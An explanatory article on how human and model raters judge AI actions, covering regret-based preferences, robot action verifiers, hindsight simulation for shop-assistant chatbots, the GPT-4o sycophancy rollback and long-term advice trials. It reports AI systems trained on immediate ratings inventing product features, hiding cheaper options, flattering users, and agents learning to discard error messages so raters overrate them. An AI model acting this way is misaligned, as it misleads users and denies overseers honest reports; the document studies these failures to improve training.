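The formula for H assumes the person knows the true action values, which depend on how the traffic responds and on the robot then driving perfectly by their preferences. Its β term allows only for random mistakes, which become very unlikely when one action is much better than the other. Someone who underestimates how fast a car is approaching from behind will get the answer wrong every time, and may do so exactly when overtaking is most dangerous.

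In the example above, suppose the cautious driver misjudges the gap and says "overtake". The model gives a cautious driver about a 1 in 400 chance of saying this, so the robot becomes 99.7% sure that the driver is aggressive. This one bad forecast can stop the robot from asking the question that would have revealed the mistake. If the same situation came up again, an answer of "slow down" would only reduce the robot's confidence to 88% and overtaking would still look best, so the question would have no value and the robot wouldn't ask it.

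The robot also makes a follow-up error. Each Q(s, a; ω) assumes that from the next step on, the robot will drive in the best way for ω, which it can't do if it still doesn't know ω. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the robot too optimistic when different drivers would later want different things. The EVOI formula also assumes the robot will ask nothing more during the drive, which they argue has the opposite effect. The combination worked well in their tests.

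"Slow down" and "overtake" are easy to picture, but an action for a robot arm is a small movement in several dimensions at once. Myers and colleagues worry that people will find such movements hard to interpret and compare, and they suggest using a simulator to show what the two movements being compared would look like. Their own experiments, in which an arm had to push an object to a goal, didn't test this, because the arm's questions were answered by a simulated expert that knew the goal and didn't have a person's difficulty imagining where a movement leads.

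### Judging the clip or judging the decision

In most preference learning in robotics, people compare two short clips of behaviour instead of two proposed actions. Researchers then need a theory of what people express when they pick a clip.

The common theory is that people compare partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

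Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead. A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of the actions in it:

regret(clip) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

The asterisks mean that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. If each clip is one action long and both start in the same state, V\*(s) cancels and only the difference in Q\* remains. This difference is the formula for H without β, so using that formula for the driving robot already meant assuming that people judge by regret.

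For example, a vehicle might move on a grid where every move earns a reward of −1. One clip shows two moves toward the goal and the other shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return theory predicts that either clip is equally likely to be preferred. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the second vehicle has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back.

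If people judged by partial return, they wouldn't need to predict anything, because the clip would contain all the relevant rewards. But they would also approve of a car speeding toward a wall if the clip ended before the crash. People who judge by regret account for the crash, but they have to predict what happens after the clip, and their predictions can be wrong.

Knox and colleagues tested the two theories with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two for most moves. They learned the rules by playing, then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

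Each theory's score is its average prediction loss, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. In terms of probability, regret typically gave about 57% to the answer a person chose, and partial return about 54%. So regret is the better description, but neither theory predicts individual answers well. In a more direct check, among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to favour the vehicle that finished in a more promising position.

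This is decent evidence that people try to look ahead, but weak evidence that they do so accurately, because these participants had just learned the rules and every move in the game had a predictable effect. The regret theory assumes that people can recognise the best actions, and Knox and colleagues expect this to hold less well where people have less expertise.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) still uses the simpler theory, fitting preferences between robot clips by summing the predicted reward over each one. In its main experiments, a scripted teacher chose between clips according to the true reward, so those experiments couldn't test what happens when a real rater considers what would happen after the clip ends.

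### When a judgment of a decision becomes a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge by regret but the software assumes partial return. The software looks for a number for each action such that the sums over clips explain people's choices. It calls this number a reward, but what it has really learned is an estimate of the advantage,

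A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

If the estimate were perfect, the mix-up would do no harm. An agent that maximizes its total advantage can score at most 0, which it gets by taking the best action every time. It even learns faster than it would from the true reward, because its score immediately reflects the consequences of a bad move.

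Comparing two clips of equal length reveals only the difference between them, so an estimate that is off by the same constant for every action fits the answers just as well. On the grid where each move has a reward of −1, a move toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Going forward and back adds up to −2, so the agent has no reason to do it. If the estimate adds 1.5 to every advantage, the two moves are worth 1.5 and −0.5, and each round trip adds up to 1. An agent that maximises the total will then shuttle back and forth forever and never deliver the parcel. If the constant is too low, an agent that ought to keep going will end the task as soon as it can.

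Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs across 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that just took the action with the highest number in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every number. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better agent by checking whether any loop had a positive total.

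Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for every later step, helps determine the constant, though not perfectly. If the ratings reflect regret, it is cleaner to take the highest-rated action without adding up ratings over future steps, because a regret-based judgment already takes the future into account.

### Changing what people compare

Researchers can also try to make people fit a theory, rather than look for one that already fits them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this, using the same delivery game.

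In the display experiment, 39 people saw each clip with its score so far, 43 saw each clip with its "opportunity cost", which is its regret, and 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to work out either the score so far or the highest final score still possible, and gave them practice pairs with feedback. A control group learned only the game. Each group had ten people, and each person compared 50 pairs without any numbers on the screen. In a further experiment, the researchers trained new groups on the delivery game and tested them on another game, with a spaceship and different rewards.

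The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question, with nine people in each group. One group was asked the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people chose the clip that is correct under the theory, first in the control group and then in the group that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had steered toward that theory.

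| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New wording | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched the answers better than partial return did, which supports the 2022 finding with new participants. This also left less room to push people further toward regret.

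All four attempts to steer people toward partial return had a statistically significant effect. For regret, displaying the numbers worked, and so did training people in the same game, but training didn't carry over to the new game and the new wording made no clear difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. In the spaceship experiment, people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to work out the required number at 4.6 out of 7, against 6.0. They still agreed more with the rule they were taught (6.6 against 4.8). So people seem to think looking ahead is the right way to judge, but find the calculation hard to do by hand.

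The display experiment comes closest to giving raters information about an action's consequences. It showed people each action's regret, meaning how much reward the action would end up losing, and their answers shifted to match regret more closely. Computing regret requires the true reward function, which the ratings are usually supposed to reveal, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. A designer might still have some of this information, such as how often a given manoeuvre fails.

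The same experiment also gives a reason to be careful about what to display. Showing people a clip's score so far made them more short-sighted, even though the score was accurate. They gave more weight to the score and less to where the vehicle was heading.

The training and wording groups were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the data of 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. These people had failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. If that many paid participants can't follow a grid game after a tutorial, raters of real robots probably misunderstand a lot too.

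The researchers steered people in order to learn better reward functions, and this mostly worked. The exception was the group trained on partial return in the original game. Their answers matched the theory well but often led to poor driving. The researchers had picked most of the clips at random, and few showed a vehicle finishing early, so the answers didn't determine the constant from the previous section. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one vehicle reached the destination improved the results.

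### A good decision with a bad result

In the games so far, a good decision always leads to a good result, because nothing is random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add tunnels, so that a good decision no longer guarantees a good result. A vehicle that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, and in their example one of the exits has a sheep on it.

Suppose that a vehicle at the mouth of a tunnel is ten moves from the destination. Driving there is worth 50 − 10 = 40. The tunnel is free and has two equally likely exits, one with the sheep and the other a single move from the destination. Entering it is worth

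½ × 49 + ½ × (−50) = −0.5

so it has a regret of 40.5. But if the vehicle gets lucky, it is now in a position worth 49, up from 40.

A third way of scoring clips, the change in expected return, includes this luck. It is the reward collected in the clip plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position. The lucky vehicle scores +9 and the one that drove sensibly scores 0, so this measure ranks the lucky vehicle higher. Regret ranks the sensible one higher, and would do so whichever exit the other vehicle came out of. The two measures always agree when there is no randomness.

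The difference affects what a robot can learn. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the better result will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the robot can't learn from their answers whether to gamble. Someone judging by regret would choose the risky clip when the prize is 11, even if that clip ended in a loss.

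Judgments of results still provide information that judgments of decisions don't, such as that winning a lottery is better than losing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest deliberately collecting both.

Getting people to give the right kind of answer may be difficult. In a version of the delivery game with tunnels, again with ten people per group, asking about "better decision-making" produced answers that matched regret 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the neutral question. The gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the intended increase. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. By one statistical test, it moved people toward regret instead.

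### Vision-language models as raters

Since 2025, several robotics groups have used a second model to compare a robot's possible next actions. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A VLA can propose several movements for the same moment, and the second model, often called a verifier, picks one. The verifier is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text.

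In *VeriSpace* (2026), each candidate action is a set of seven numbers, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for the gripper, and the verifier has to tell apart candidates that differ only slightly. Myers and colleagues expected people to struggle with this kind of comparison. A model can learn to make it from large amounts of data, but what it learns depends on where the labels come from.

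*RoboMonkey* (2025) trains a verifier on recorded demonstrations. The verifier learns to rate one candidate movement higher than another if it is numerically closer to what the demonstrator did. This comparison doesn't use outcomes, so a movement that reaches for a cup from the other side gets a low rating even if it would work just as well.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lets the robot act, then labels its actions according to whether it completed the task. Once trained, the basic verifier receives only the current camera view, the robot's own position and the proposed movement, and it judges the movement using what it learned from many past outcomes. The labels are rough, because a good early movement gets a bad label if the robot drops the object at the end. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) reduces this problem by running the candidate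 actions from matched starting states, so that a movement doesn't look bad just because the robot tried it in a harder situation.

Other systems use a world model to predict what the camera will see if the robot makes a given movement, and show the rater that prediction. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), an off-the-shelf VLM compares successive predicted images and estimates how much closer each one brings the robot to finishing the task. The robot then carries out the candidate movement with the highest total. *TrAct* (2026) has the same VLM score predicted videos from 0 to 50.

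Predicted outcomes seem to help. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) tests a verifier that decides whether a robot should continue its planned movements. When the verifier had all its inputs, the robot succeeded in 76.4% of attempts at five hard tasks. Removing the predicted images lowered success to 71.6%, the largest drop for any input. Removing the real camera image instead lowered it to 72.4%, so the predicted images mattered about as much as the real one.

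*SIMPACT* (2025) gives a VLM access to a physics simulation. In one comparison, the VLM had to propose and judge actions by its own reasoning alone, and it couldn't reliably identify the ones that would succeed. But more input isn't always better. With 20 sampled actions instead of 10, success at stacking bowls fell from 60% to 20%, possibly because VLMs reason less well over long inputs.

With a prediction, the rater has less to forecast itself, but the world model that makes the prediction can also be wrong. A world model that has seen only successful attempts has little basis for predicting a failure, so *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) trains its world model on the robot's failures as well as its successes. The rater can also miss facts about the scene, since the VLM in *DREAMSTEER* views it through a single camera. The prediction also ends when the candidate movement does, so a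 rater that scores visible progress may undervalue a step that helps only later, like opening the microwave in the household game.

Even when the prediction is good, the VLM has to interpret it correctly. *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) tested a range of VLMs as sources of reward for robots and found none that did well across all tasks. Rewards from the paper's own model, trained for this purpose, taught a real robot better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people.

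*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) limits the damage from a VLM's mistakes. It asks a VLM to compare pairs of images from a task, given the goal in words, and uses the VLM's preferences to learn how promising each situation is. The robot then gets a bonus for moving to a more promising situation and an equal penalty for moving back, so it gains nothing from the endless shuttling described earlier. If the VLM is wrong about which situations are promising, the robot may learn more slowly, but the best way to do the task stays the same.

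## Rating advice before anyone has acted on it

Unlike a robot that carries out the action it proposes, a chatbot that recommends a television leaves the purchase to the customer, so the value of its advice depends on what the customer decides. Most of what the customer believes about the televisions may also come from the chatbot. In that case, the chatbot supplies much of the forecast used to rate it.

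People often rate advice before anyone has acted on it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared chatbots' replies to people seeking advice about their well-being with top-voted replies from Reddit. Across two studies with 210 participants, the experts ranked the chatbots higher overall and higher for effectiveness, which they judged only by reading the advice. They also ranked OpenAI's GPT-4o above its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

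### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide an exchange into an interaction phase, when the person talks to the AI, and an acting phase, when the person makes decisions and lives with the results. The person's utility is the total reward in the acting phase. Someone who rates the advice m as soon as the conversation ends is estimating its foresight value:

foresight(m) = E[utility], with the state s drawn from the person's belief after hearing m

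The hindsight value uses a world model's belief instead:

hindsight(m) = E[utility], with s drawn from a world model whose input leaves out m

In both formulas the advice affects what the person does next, as it should. In the foresight value it also affects how well the person expects things to go.

In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. An honest chatbot sends the customer away, which is worth 0 in both foresight and hindsight. A chatbot that falsely says one of the sets has 8K gets a foresight value of 1 and a hindsight value of −1. The lie therefore earns one point more than honesty when the chatbot is trained on foresight, and one point less when it is trained on hindsight.

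The customer in this example has read everything the chatbot wrote, so the problem is different from the one with the discarded error message, which the rater never saw.

### How the training works

The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. Liang and colleagues trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Each comparison went like this:

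1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. The customer reasons in writing, then picks one of three items or none.
3. The world model reports the outcome, such as whether the item meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which store gave the better service, taking into account both the conversation and the outcome.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation.

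They used the comparisons to train the chatbot in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) follows the usual RLHF steps, with a reward model fitted to the comparisons. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the reply, so it also scores advice without information about the outcome, but it was trained on comparisons from customers who knew how their purchases turned out.

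In the third step, customers learn about either just the item they bought ("partial hindsight") or all three items ("oracle hindsight").

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

The chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops, Italian restaurants or data science courses. In every conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing could be positive or negative about a feature, or not mention it. The chatbot saw the full listings, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else.

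Utility is 0 if the customer picks nothing and −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Suppose a customer needs 8K and can choose between two 8K sets at $1,807 and $1,475 and a 4K set at $953. The $1,475 set has a utility of 1, the $1,807 set has a utility of 1,475/1,807 = 0.82, and the 4K set has a utility of −1.

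In all three settings, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop setting, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

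Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. Those customers would have done better to leave without asking. The hindsight figure is only 0.18 partly because some customers had just three unsuitable items to choose from and couldn't have scored above 0.

When a listing left out a detail, the chatbots trained on immediate feedback often supplied a favorable one. In one conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution and were priced at $1,860 and $1,438. A third was priced at $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. The chatbot recommended the third, saying that it had 8K and could play 3D films, even though 3D was listed as unsupported. After training with hindsight, the chatbot recommended the $1,438 television.

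The habit carried over to other subjects. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping, then gave it standard tests of truthfulness. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which asks a model to spot made-up answers, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. On the hallucination tasks in another benchmark, TrustLLM, the corresponding averages were 44%, 43% and 50%.

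### What 200 shoppers thought

The simulated customers might have been unusually easy to fool, so Liang and colleagues also recruited the human shoppers described at the start. For each of ten randomly drawn shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. After the second rating, buyers could keep their item or return it. The "regret rate" counts these returns rather than measuring regret as a gap between action values.

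| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings didn't show which chatbot was better. A developer who saw only the top row would have called it a tie, or slightly preferred the chatbot that led most of its buyers to return their purchases.

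Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, however, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher utility. Users of the other chatbot showed no significant relationship between the two. Immediate ratings can apparently be informative about an honest adviser but stop being so once someone trains the adviser to score well on them.

The study's findings are less certain than one would expect from 200 participants. Liang and colleagues wrote the chatbots' replies in advance, so the ten people who used a chatbot in a given scenario all drew on the same set of replies. The study therefore has only ten samples of each chatbot's behaviour, one per scenario, but its significance tests compare individual ratings. The participants were also shopping to meet requirements the researchers had set, in a five-minute task that paid $1.10. Those who bought nothing received no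 further information, so they could not have learned whether a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable television.

### Are the model's own predictions good enough?

RLHS simulates outcomes because real ones are slow to appear and sometimes harmful. In the published version, from July 2026, Liang and colleagues claim that the benefit holds even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own world model. If so, the method would take few resources and would improve as models do.

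Their theorem covers a narrower point, which is how much a rater loses by seeing only the first N steps of the future. Assume that rewards always lie between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Then the difference in utility between two policies, measured over N steps, is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with fifty. Liang and colleagues also assume that raters choose by the logistic rule from the driving study. They conclude that with enough hindsight, raters choose almost as they would if they could see the whole future.

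None of this limits how wrong a simulated future can be. Liang and colleagues instead argue informally that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

This argument deals with manipulation but not with honest mistakes. Go back to the television that lacks 8K, and suppose that the simulator gives it a probability q of having 8K. A chatbot that sells it as an 8K set can expect a rating of

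q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

and an honest chatbot gets 0. Honesty wins whenever q is below one half, so even a rather poor simulator can give the right training signal. But if the simulator wrongly thinks that the set probably has 8K, training teaches the chatbot to sell it. A chatbot and a simulator built from the same model are likely to share mistakes like this, and then nothing in the loop will correct them.

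The simulation has two parts that need different information. The part that predicts the customer's decision must include the conversation, because the purpose is to find out what this advice leads people to do. The part that predicts the outcome needs the facts about the product and must leave out the conversation. Otherwise, a language model that has just processed a sales pitch about 8K resolution may well describe a delighted customer watching films in 8K, and the chatbot could again raise its ratings by exaggerating.

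Separating the chatbot's advice from the customer's action is easy in a shop, where the action is a choice from A to D. It is harder when the advice is a draft of a message to an estranged brother. Sending the message means sending the chatbot's own words, and the simulator can't predict the brother's reply without them. The chatbot could learn to write messages that get warm replies from the simulator but not from the brother. Liang and colleagues didn't test a case like this.

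They did test a weaker simulator, replacing the 70B model with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. The reported uncertainties could easily account for the gap between 0.12 and 0.18.

The small model's simulations kept most of the benefit, but the task was only to report whether a product had a certain feature, which the listing either stated or left blank. There is no similar record to check when predicting whether a career change will work out.

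Even an accurate view of the outcome can leave out information that matters. A customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks had three options, but couldn't see their prices. The $950 and $770 machines had adjustable racks, and the listing for the $584 machine didn't specify. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 machine qualified. After the customer bought it, partial hindsight confirmed that its racks were adjustable but didn't reveal that a cheaper machine had them too, so the chatbot received no penalty for hiding that option. Oracle hindsight would have revealed it, but in real life people rarely learn much about the options they turned down.

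Liang and colleagues also checked whether their simulated customers behaved like people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the model's preference between two stores matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched participants' 95% of the time. The agreement on stores is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of matching it in all ten scenarios.

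The evidence for RLHS comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and from tasks that involve a single choice with one checkable requirement. Larger models might be better simulators, but they might also be better at finding the simulator's errors. Liang and colleagues expect that a simple simulation won't be enough when events unfold in several stages.

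Researchers have used longer simulations to evaluate financial advice, though not to train the adviser. Stanford's business school describes a study in which most simulated users over 30 accumulated meaningful savings and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following such advice would bring people closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, but that the AI's advice adjusts spending poorly after a change in income. Someone reading a single sensible-looking answer might never notice that weakness. These results are for people who follow the advice, and would not apply to someone who gives up saving after three months.

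### Thumbs-up at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran the nearest thing to a full-scale version of the shopping experiment when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

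The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

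Several things changed at once, so this isn't a clean test of on-the-spot ratings. The release process is better evidence. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, and the results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The model had been trained partly on users' immediate approval, so measuring that approval again was likely to miss any fault that users enjoyed.

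The expert testers also made snapshot judgments, but theirs were closer to the truth. They were experienced model designers who compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written standards, whereas users could press a button if they liked an answer.

Former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views can be right if complaints are more reliable than praise. The shopping study gives some reason to think they are, because a customer who has been told a pleasant falsehood has no reason to complain until they discover it.

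### Ratings from users who came back

Some chatbot users return to a conversation after acting on the advice, so their ratings can reflect what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an AI classifier to flag conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over a personal decision, for instance by scripting messages to a partner.

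Conversations with this kind of risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was far below average when there were signs that users had let the chatbot's words or decisions replace their own. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude often said they regretted it immediately, and a common complaint was that the message hadn't sounded like them.

This looks like the shopping result in real life, but the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, which partly explains the low ratings. The ratings before and after also come from different conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated other advice.

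The pattern also didn't hold for false beliefs. Users who showed signs of having adopted one gave more thumbs-up than average, even though some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief. People don't correct their ratings after living through the consequences if they explain those consequences with the same false belief.

Training on human preferences does not always make advice more overbearing. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite overbearing advice and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected replies with a standard preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer and, in this case, had honesty and harmlessness among its aims. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often the advice was overbearing. Raw thumbs-up data would have suggested an increase, so other parts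 of the training signal may have counteracted it, though not enough to improve the advice.

### Following people for weeks

Trials that assign people to different advisers avoid some of these problems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about their well-being before and after the conversation, and again two to three weeks later.

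By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. Yet the group that discussed personal problems had no better well-being than the control group. On the researchers' combined scale, their well-being was 0.09 lower right after the conversation (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15) and 0.02 lower at follow-up, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

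The trial also shows why asking people later whether advice helped can mislead. Participants who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was just as large for advice about hobbies, so it isn't good evidence that the advice itself helped. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better afterwards, whatever the advice is.

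The advice may still have been useful, even though the trial found no extra benefit. The control group had a pleasant conversation with the same chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial how either group would have fared without talking to it. The well-being scale also combined ten questionnaires, so useful help with a difficult manager might not change someone's score much.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied the adviser's manner instead. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned chatbot or talked regularly with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics the researchers chose because agreeing with the user could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep.

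Users of the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. But at the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

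The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. They found no difference in general mood between the three styles. Still, participants rated the sycophantic version higher after conversations throughout the three weeks, and none of the later measures showed a matching benefit. This complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because a user can be satisfied with a chatbot for weeks without being any better off.

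Longer contact with a chatbot can do some good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a tool built to support students' well-being, found that loneliness and the sense of belonging changed more favourably among students who had the tool, though the effects were tiny (0.03 and 0.04 on a standardised scale).

These trials measured how people's lives were going in general, so their results can't show whether someone who ended a friendship with a chatbot's encouragement was later glad they did. The keep-or-return question in the shopping study came closer, because it was about one decision and people answered it after learning something new about that decision. A chatbot could ask a similar question a month after giving advice, although only users who were still around could answer.

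## Training an agent on approval of single actions

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues for rewarding each action for how promising it looks beforehand, because a capable agent can learn to tamper with the outcomes that people use to judge it. This is nearly the opposite of always showing raters the outcome first. Showing raters a simulated outcome did fix most of the problem with the shop assistant, which had learned to mislead customers when immediate ratings were its reward.

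Lang and colleagues describe precisely how badly training can go when raters don't see everything, and snapshot ratings are an extreme case of this.

### Ratings from a partial view

In their model, the agent sees a computer's full state, while the rater sees only a log. Each policy π therefore has two values: J(π), the average reward it earns, and J_obs(π), the average reward it appears to earn from the log. If a developer treats the ratings as accurate and collects enough of them, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

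In the software example, the agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can now stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. If the agent discards error messages, a failure subtracts 6 instead, because the user would rather know about it.

After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees such a log thinks the two explanations equally likely. The rater values the log at

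½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 6) = −2

A failure in plain view gets 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it raises the rating by 2 points. A success is worth 11 and appears in the log either way. Trying with errors discarded therefore seems to be worth

½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5

when it is really worth 3. Trying openly is worth 3.5 and looks it, so training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors.

A more suspicious rater would stop this, but suspicion causes a different problem. In the right half of the table, CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver hides a failure.

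| After installing the driver | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second situation the agent should stop. But stopping looks like hiding a failure, and a real error message in the log looks better than no message, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will almost certainly fail.

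Lang and colleagues name these two problems deceptive inflation and overjustification. For a single run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater values it too highly, or zero if the rater doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the rater values it too low. Averaging over all the runs a policy produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Compared with the truly best policy π\*, a policy π shows

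- deceptive inflation if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π\*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π\*)
- overjustification if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π\*) and J(π) < J(π\*)

In the left half of the table, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. In the right half, trying CUDA openly lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Overjustification can look like conscientiousness. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, so the supervisor is very well informed but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

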